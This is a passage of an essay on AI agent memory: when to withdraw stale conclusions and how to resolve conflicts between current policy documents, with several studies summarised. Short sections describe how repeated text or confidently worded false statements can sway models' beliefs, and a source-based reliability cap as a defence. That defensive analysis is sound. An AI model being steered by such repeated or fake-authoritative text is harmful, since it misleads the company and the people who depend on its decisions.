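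These figures need caution because Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests, did not record how many times they ran each system, and used the same model to propose links and to judge them. This is also a third paper with Yiqi Wang as first author. Even people found the links hard to classify. On the cases that two annotators labelled, their agreement on the type of dependency was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people disagree about whether a conclusion depends on a premise strictly or weakly, a company cannot expect a model to settle the question.

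### Noticing a change is only half the repair

After the agent withdraws a conclusion, it has to work out a new one, and it can get that wrong too. In *MemShift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the two steps separately. They generated a year of emails, calendar entries and other records for invented people, and had a model derive 48 facts about each person. Some, such as the person's employer, could be read straight from a record. Six required a calculation under the person's own definition. For example, "important contacts" might mean everyone with whom the person had at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

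The researchers then changed the records or the definitions. The accuracy on the affected facts is:

accuracy = (1 − m) r + m a

Here m is the share of changes that the memory misses, r is the share of rebuilt facts that are right, and a is the accuracy of the facts it didn't rebuild. Suppose a memory misses 10% of the changes, and 10% of the facts it didn't rebuild happen to be right. The overall accuracy is 23.5% if its model rebuilds 25% of the other facts correctly, and 86.5% if it rebuilds 95% of them correctly.

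The low figure is realistic for small models. The four open-weight models in the test recalculated at most 25% of the changed calculated facts correctly, while exact recalculation by software got at least 91% right. After a change of definition, a memory system that never detected the change got 7.5% of these facts right. One that detected nearly every change and used Qwen3.5-9B to rederive the facts got 6.7% right. Good dependency records did not help there, because the model usually got the calculation wrong.

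Stronger models did much better when they received enough of the records. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rebuilt 50.0% of the changed calculated facts from a selection of the records and 91.8% from all the relevant ones, but the latter took up to 44,357 tokens per fact. Having the model write a small program for each definition, which software then ran, used fewer tokens. With Qwen3.5-9B, this closed most of the gap to exact recalculation, though the programs also tended to return values for deleted records.

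Xu and colleagues also tested whether an agent can use its own citations as a list of dependencies. The software rebuilt a fact whenever the group of records the model had cited changed or the definition did. It missed 16.9% of the changed facts after records changed and 32.4% after definitions changed. Most misses involved records that became relevant only after the model had written the fact, so the model could not have cited them.

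Booking 71 is the same kind of case. On 5 February, the agent would have cited Policy A and the invoice, and neither changed. The finding failed because a new document arrived. Doyle's out-list handles this with the entry "a later policy covers 12 March", but a list of citations doesn't. Some facts change without any new record, such as when a policy expires. An agent that relies on citations therefore needs a second rule that rechecks findings when a new document covers the same subject, and a third that rechecks them when a relevant date passes.

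### Withdrawing everything, or nothing

If links are too hard to get right, a company could instead clear the agent's findings whenever something changes. In Fallout, this was as safe as Tether for objects with a failed dependency, but it took 32% more checks. The gap would widen if failures arrived steadily instead of late and together.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* compares expected losses in a small example. An agent has a plan for three projects: a software implementation, an audit, and a release that needs both. A notice then invalidates the audit. On a scale where 1 means getting all three decisions wrong, leaving the plan alone has an expected loss of 0.25. Resetting both the implementation and the audit has an expected loss of 0.125, because in half the cases the agent repeats finished work on the implementation. Updating only the audit has no expected loss, but to do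 that the agent needs a correct link between the notice and the work it invalidates.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that leaves a team and returns after others have changed the shared work. The system compares the agent's saved memory with the changes made while it was away. One model step proposes changes that might undermine a memory, and another decides whether they do. In a test of conflicting information, restoring the whole memory brought back every outdated item in the cases where the old state had lapsed, and starting from an empty memory lost every valid item. TRACE kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the outdated information, depending on the model.

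When a new record explicitly replaced an old one, the system gave no consistent improvement over simpler memories. On the knock-on changes from *STALE*, however, it was 18.5 to 27.5 points more accurate than the best simpler method, using roughly 2.3 times the tokens. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that it can still miss a dependency and let an outdated memory through, or check too broadly and discard a useful one. Its accuracy also fell from 73% for the shortest absences to 43% for the longest.

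### Where the links already exist

Software projects are the best case, because their build files already list the libraries they depend on. Tether replayed 24 real security advisories for the Go programming language. The model correctly copied 332 of the 334 relevant links from the build files. When a user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, the agent published none of the programs that depended on the faulty code, compared with 62% when it used separate facts.

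Even there, the agent had to notice the failure. When the user only mentioned an advisory while asking for something else, the model usually didn't work out which versions the advisory covered, and the agent published two thirds of the faulty versions themselves. Software that reads the advisories and the dependency files directly would avoid both steps of interpretation.

Calculations are nearly as good, because a formula or query specifies its inputs. If the agent writes a program to compute a figure, the software can log what the program read and rerun it when an input changes or a new row arrives. The figure still has to be defined correctly, and somebody should check the program before anyone relies on it.

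Contracts probably fall in between. Many clauses name the clauses or schedules they are subject to, and an amendment usually identifies the agreement it changes, so software could extract many of the links from the text. But none of these researchers tested contracts. A change to one clause can also alter the effect of another that doesn't mention it, for example when a new definition of "working day" moves a deadline.

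Tracking what a conclusion rests on is hardest with ordinary policies, reports and notes, since they seldom name their sources. A recommendation against a supplier may rest on a dozen documents and an overall impression the model formed from them.

For the hotel claims, the company can avoid this problem by having software pick the cap by night and country. The software can then store the night and the identifier of the table row it used with each verdict. When Policy B gives the €150 row an end date of 28 February, the software looks up the verdicts linked to that row and withdraws those for later nights. It withdraws the verdict on booking 71 and keeps the one on booking 58, without needing a model to reconstruct the reasons for either.

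When a model draws conclusions from prose, a company can test the recorded links to source documents before deciding how far to trust them. Staff could take a hundred stored conclusions, list the documents each one needs, and compare their lists with the agent's. The sample should include conclusions that draw on documents from different months, since those are the links that Tether lost. If the agent's lists omit a necessary document for more than one or two of the hundred conclusions, the agent should reread the current documents before it refuses a claim or cancels an order, and use its stored conclusions only to find where to look.

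## Who decides when two current documents disagree?

If an agent records which policy each verdict rests on, it can tell which verdicts to withdraw when a policy changes. That record doesn't help when two policies in force contradict each other. In the earlier example, the finance department caps hotel claims at €160 and the travel office caps them at €180. Dates can't settle which cap applies, but the company still has to pay or refuse a €170 claim.

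There are four main ways to handle a disagreement between two current documents. Software can apply a fixed order of precedence or estimate which source is more reliable. The agent can ask the documents' owner to decide or show the user both versions.

### The lawyers' rules

Lawyers use three principles to decide which of two conflicting rules applies. *Lex superior* gives priority to the rule from the higher authority, *lex specialis* to the more specific rule, and *lex posterior* to the later one. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of methods for checking whether companies follow the rules that bind them, lists all three.

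A fixed order of precedence suits an agent that decides claims because anyone can work out the result beforehand. Two travellers with the same claim get the same answer, and an auditor can check it without asking why a model preferred one passage. People also set the order before they know whose claims it will decide.

| Conflict | Rule that settles it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A (€150) and Policy B (€180), night in April | Later | €180 |
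| Policy B (€180) and the Swiss notice (€220), night in Zurich | More specific | €220 |
| Finance (€160) and travel office (€180), where finance has the final say on spending | Higher authority | €160 |
| Finance (€160) and travel office (€180), where neither outranks the other | None | Undecided |

In the review's wording, each rule selects the winner and discards the loser. That goes too far, because the losing document can still apply in part. Policy B displaces Policy A only from 1 March, and the Swiss notice displaces Policy B only in Switzerland. The Catholic Church's code of canon law states this kind of limit explicitly, since a later decree replaces an earlier one only to the extent that they conflict.

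*A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts* (2024) goes further and argues that when the specific rule is preferred, there was no conflict to resolve. That matches the Swiss case, where both caps are correct. The hard cases are those in the last row and those where the precedence rules give different answers.

### When the rules point different ways

Suppose that in June 2026 the finance director, who outranks the travel office, announces that no hotel may cost more than €200 a night and doesn't mention Switzerland. A traveller then claims €210 for a night in Zurich. The company should refuse the claim if the higher-ranking or later document takes precedence, but pay it if the more specific one, the Swiss notice, does.

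Courts face the same problem. In an example from *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012), an army relies on the higher-ranking of two norms when it decides against Bob, a foreigner who wants to enlist to gain citizenship. Bob replies that the lower-ranking norm explicitly covers foreigners in his position.

The company therefore needs to decide which rule to apply first, and published orderings differ. Canon law applies the more specific of two contrary decrees and uses their dates only if they are equally specific, so the traveller would get the €210. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing companies' AI systems, first compares policies by a priority number. If the numbers are equal, a policy that denies beats one that allows. Specificity and version matter only after that.

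Under that second order, the company refuses the claim even if it gives both policies the same priority. The Swiss notice would never have any effect, because Policy B denies everything above €180 and a denial takes precedence over specificity. Putting denials first makes sense for access to confidential files, where a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong permission, but in a travel policy it cancels every generous exception.

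Brewka's *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* lets software reason about the ranking like any other statement. In the paper's legal example, a later law conflicts with a higher law, and the program draws no conclusion until a further rule ranks authority above recency. Not guessing is a sensible default for a company's software too when nobody has written down which rule comes first. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) similarly proposes that when the highest-ranked authorities conflict, the system should report that it lacks a sufficient basis for an answer.

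### Fixed rules on 73,000 documents

The best evidence for explicit rules on a large document store comes from a Chinese company's test of its own product. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepKnown, which answers questions about public-service rules. As each document arrives, a model extracts its issuer, dates, region and the group it covers, and people review the results. For each question, the software removes documents that don't apply, then ranks the rest by similarity. It excludes a document only when confidence in the extracted details is high. If too little remains, it relaxes one condition at a time before declining to answer.

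On 200 questions over about 73,000 documents, DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100. Google's hosted document search, without such rules, scored 88.1. Seven of the hosted service's answers were fluent and cited sources but were completely wrong, including one that gave an allowance for doctoral graduates as 80,000 yuan instead of 200,000.

The two systems also used different models and indexes, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Eight of the hosted service's answers scored zero because they were empty or had no citation, which accounts for up to 4 of the 9.6 points. The researchers wrote each question around a known source document, so the rules had to find the document that applied. The test doesn't measure how well a precedence order chooses between two documents that both apply.

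### Weighing sources by reliability

A strict ranking of sources doesn't account for how much evidence there is on each side. If the top-ranked policy contains a typo, it still overrides twenty correct documents below it. Estimating each source's reliability instead lets the agent weigh those twenty documents together against the policy.

Suppose Policy B gives €180 and three undated FAQ pages give €150. The company has checked old documents and found that policies are right 95% of the time and FAQ pages 80%. Assume that the cap is one of these two figures and that both were equally likely at the start. A source that is right with probability r then supports its figure with odds of:

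r / (1 − r)

The policy gives odds of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1, for €180. Each FAQ page gives 0.8 / 0.2, or 4 to 1, for €150. Odds from independent sources multiply, so three pages give 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. The combined odds are 64 to 19 for €150, so the agent is 77% sure of the wrong cap.

But the pages probably aren't independent. If one person wrote a page and two colleagues copied it, the three count as one source, with odds of 4 to 1. The odds then favor the policy by 19 to 4, so the agent gives €180 a probability of 83%.

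Even a modest suspicion of copying is enough to change the result. If c is the probability that all three pages come from one original, the odds for €150 are:

(0.8c + 0.8³(1 − c)) / (0.2c + 0.2³(1 − c))

This falls below 19 once c passes about 11%. People in a company routinely paste from one page into another, so the suspicion should usually be much stronger than that. Whether the software recognises copies therefore matters more to the method than whether FAQ pages are right 80% or 75% of the time.

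Truth discovery is the problem of finding correct values among many conflicting sources. In 2007 Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu proposed estimating the reliability of sources and the truth of their values together. A source is reliable if its values are probably true, and a value is probably true if reliable sources give it, so a program recalculates each estimate from the other until the numbers settle. Nobody has to supply correct answers, but a large group of copies can look reliable because they agree. In 2009 Xin Luna Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava used shared mistakes to detect copying. Two accurate sources will agree even if neither copied the other, but two sources with the same unusual error probably have a common origin. These methods need many values from each source, and a typical FAQ page has only a few, so a company would do better to compare the pages'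 wording and edit histories.

### Language models and repeated text

A language model that reads the conflicting passages makes the same mistake without any arithmetic. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory tables about invented people and things, and varied the source named above each table. The models favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media accounts.

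Repetition overturned this order. When the researchers printed the social media account's table twice, all 13 models came to prefer it to the government's, and the probability of the answer shifted by 30 percentage points on average. When they instead printed the table once under the names of two accounts that agreed, the shift was 6 points. So the models responded mainly to repeated text, and much less to the number of sources. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original order.

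The test allowed no reasoning before the answer, and the largest models had 72 billion parameters, so leading models may do better. Either way, the remedy is simple. Software can print each claim once, followed by a list of the pages that contain it. Finding those pages takes some work, since copies of a claim in real documents are rarely identical.

### Merging documents as equals

Belief merging, the branch of belief revision for this situation, combines several sources instead of adding one new statement to an old set. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez formulated its standard conditions. Under one of these conditions, a merging method can't favour either of two sources if both respect the constraints. If the constraint is that each night has one cap, merging the finance department's €160 with the travel office's €180 therefore gives "€160 or €180". An agent can then pay a €150 claim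 and refuse a €200 one, but it still can't decide the €170 claim.

With more sources, the result depends on how the method combines disagreements. Minimising the total disagreement follows the majority, so three copied FAQ pages override the policy. Minimising the largest disagreement with any one source produces a tie between €150 and €180. If the software measures disagreement in euros, minimising the largest disagreement turns caps of €160 and €180 into €170, which nobody issued. The travel office could then get its €180 by asking for €200.

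These odd results come from the difference between facts and decisions. The FAQ calculation made sense because the company had set one cap, which the pages reported accurately or inaccurately. When two departments each set a cap, there is no true figure for the software to estimate. Reliability is a good basis for choosing between two reports of a supplier's late deliveries, but settling a dispute between the finance department and the travel office requires knowing which of them has the authority to set the cap.

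### Memories that store probabilities

Some developers have designed agent memory to account for how reliable each statement is. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes Nous, which stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it by Bayes' rule as statements arrive. Singh compared Nous with "last write wins", which keeps the newest value, on 385 questions about long conversations. Last write wins scored slightly higher under a lenient AI grader (72.5 to 69.6) and slightly lower on a strict word-matching measure (36.3 to 36.8). The conversations rarely contained contradictions, and Nous treated every statement as equally reliable, so it had few conflicts to resolve and could not favor more reliable statements.

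Singh then had a model estimate reliability from wording, with "maybe" lowering it and "confirmed" raising it. On a new set of invented scenarios with conflicting statements, Nous found the current value every time, compared with 67% for last write wins and 90% for a model that read all the statements. Speakers who sounded sure were right in these scenarios. In another group, where they were wrong, Nous scored 0% and last write wins 42%.

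Wording is little use for company policies, because the finance department and the travel office both write in a confident tone, and so does whoever writes the FAQ. It is also easy to fake. Singh's system gave false statements in an authoritative style a reliability of 0.96. The proposed fix is a ceiling based on where a statement came from:

reliability = min(reliability of the origin, reliability of the wording)

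When untrusted channels were capped at a rating of 0.2, 50 false statements failed to shift a belief established by four trusted statements. An attacker gains nothing by repeating a claim through a source rated 0.5, because in the odds formula that source contributes odds of 1 to 1, which repetition doesn't increase. The protection failed for channels rated above about 0.55.

The ceiling also blocks true corrections. When Singh sent accurate ones through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. An employee who points out a misprint in Policy B by chat message would probably have little effect. The ceiling also fails if a trusted tool repeats an untrusted statement, unless the software records the original source, which Singh didn't implement. These results come from simulations in which Singh assigned the reliability levels by hand. The policy test in *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings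 for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* has a similar limit. Every low-authority Slack rumour in it is wrong, so a system could handle all of them correctly by always distrusting Slack.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, keep rival conclusions side by side and show the agent all of them with their probabilities. After several failed calls to an online service, for instance, the memory holds both "the service is down" and "the service is limiting requests", so the agent may try again later. Each new piece of support, of strength Δ, raises a conclusion's probability p to:

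1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ)

If each FAQ page counted as support of 0.8, three copies would raise the score for €150 from 0.8 to 0.96 and then to the system's maximum of 0.99. The agent would still see €180 as an alternative, which is better than losing it, but the wrong amount would have the higher score.

### A test on invented company documents

*Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker et al., 2026) introduces DRQA, a set of 568 questions about invented companies. Each question comes with one document that has the right answer, one with a wrong answer, one with an outdated answer, and two that don't answer it. A harder version has ten documents per question, and still only one has the right answer. Every model scored 0% without the documents, so the models couldn't answer from what they learned in training.

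The best score was 21.5% with five documents and 13.0% with ten, compared with 17.8% and 10.6% when the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, simply read everything. The better method asks the model whether each document alone contains enough information to answer. It adds a measure of how sure the model is of the next word when it reads only that document, then pushes the answer towards the top-scoring document and away from the bottom one. The first measure accounted for most of the improvement, but it is better at spotting irrelevant documents than wrong ones, because an outdated policy also contains enough information to answer a question about the cap.

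Picking at random among the three documents that contain an answer would score 33%, so these results look worse than guessing. This is partly because the grading covers only the first sentence of each answer. In one example, the grader marked several methods wrong for starting with a note that the documents disagreed, which a company might prefer to a confident guess. The models are also small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the prompt left out each document's date and format, although some documents mention a date in the text.

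DRQA therefore shows that small models choose badly when they have little besides the text to go on. It leaves out the conflicts in the hotel example, where sources differ in authority, such as a draft slide deck and an approved finance report, or in scope, such as a regional figure and a company-wide one.

### Showing the user both

An agent that shows both figures avoids making a decision for the company. This works well for differences of opinion, and it can help even with hotel caps, because an employee who sees both caps can book below the lower one. Models don't reliably do this unprompted. When Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as a third option, eight of the 13 models gave it a probability below 10%, even though the source names were the only basis for choosing between the two tables.

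This approach leaves the company's problem to somebody with less information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the same website where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, applied within a week, and was refused.

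In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers, and that the customer, Moffatt, could have found the correct rule on the page the chatbot linked to. The tribunal rejected both arguments, holding the company responsible for everything on its website and seeing no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

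The chatbot linked to the correct page, but the link didn't protect the airline, because the customer wasn't told that the page and the chatbot's answer disagreed. The airline's own view of which text was authoritative didn't protect it either. The airline also referred to its formal tariff but didn't produce the relevant part. An agent can use an internal order of precedence to choose its answer, but a customer who couldn't have known about that order may still win a dispute.

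The tribunal's reasoning about who should do the checking also applies to an employee claiming expenses, although the sum was small, the decision doesn't bind other courts, and Moffatt was a consumer, whose legal position differs from an employee's. If an agent shows an employee two caps, it should state plainly that they conflict, give the lower one as the safe choice, and name the person who can settle the matter.

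### How many decisions owners can handle

Only the owner can end the conflict, by withdrawing or rewriting a document. Owners also know what they meant. The finance director can clear up the Zurich claim by saying whether the €200 limit was meant to cover Switzerland, which can't be worked out from a precedence rule.

Besides naming an owner for every document, the company has to give one person the final say on each subject. Otherwise, the finance department and the travel office, which each own one of the two caps, may each defend their own.

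Nobody appears to have published how many such decisions an owner can make in a day. Wang and colleagues report that human review "does not disappear" in their system, but they don't report how many reviewers it needs. Their service handles about 100,000 calls on a working day, so sending one call in a hundred to a person would mean 1,000 referrals a day.

Referring each conflict to a person once, instead of every question it affects, can save repeated work. Suppose an internal agent answers 1,000 questions a day and one in 50 runs into an unresolved conflict. At ten minutes each, referring all 20 questions takes more than three hours a day, and many will be about the same two conflicting hotel caps.

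The company could instead refer each conflict once and correct the documents. If one in 1,000 judged pairs is a real conflict, as assumed earlier, a store of a million chunks has about 720 conflicts. Settling them at half an hour each takes 360 hours, or about six hours for each of 60 owners. That is manageable if someone else first removes the false alarms from automated detection. These rates are guesses, but referring conflicts will take less time than referring questions whenever employees repeatedly ask about the same rule.

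Software can reduce the work further by deciding the claims on which the documents agree, so that only claims between €160 and €180 have to wait. The agent can ask the person in charge a single question about those claims and apply the answer to all of them.

Some answers will come late or not at all, so each kind of decision needs a deadline and a fallback. For the €170 claim, the sensible fallback is to pay. The traveller followed a rule the company had published, and the claim exceeds the lower cap by only €10, less than it would cost to have two managers discuss it. Cancelling a supplier's contract because two policies disagree is much harder to undo, so the agent should wait for a person to decide.
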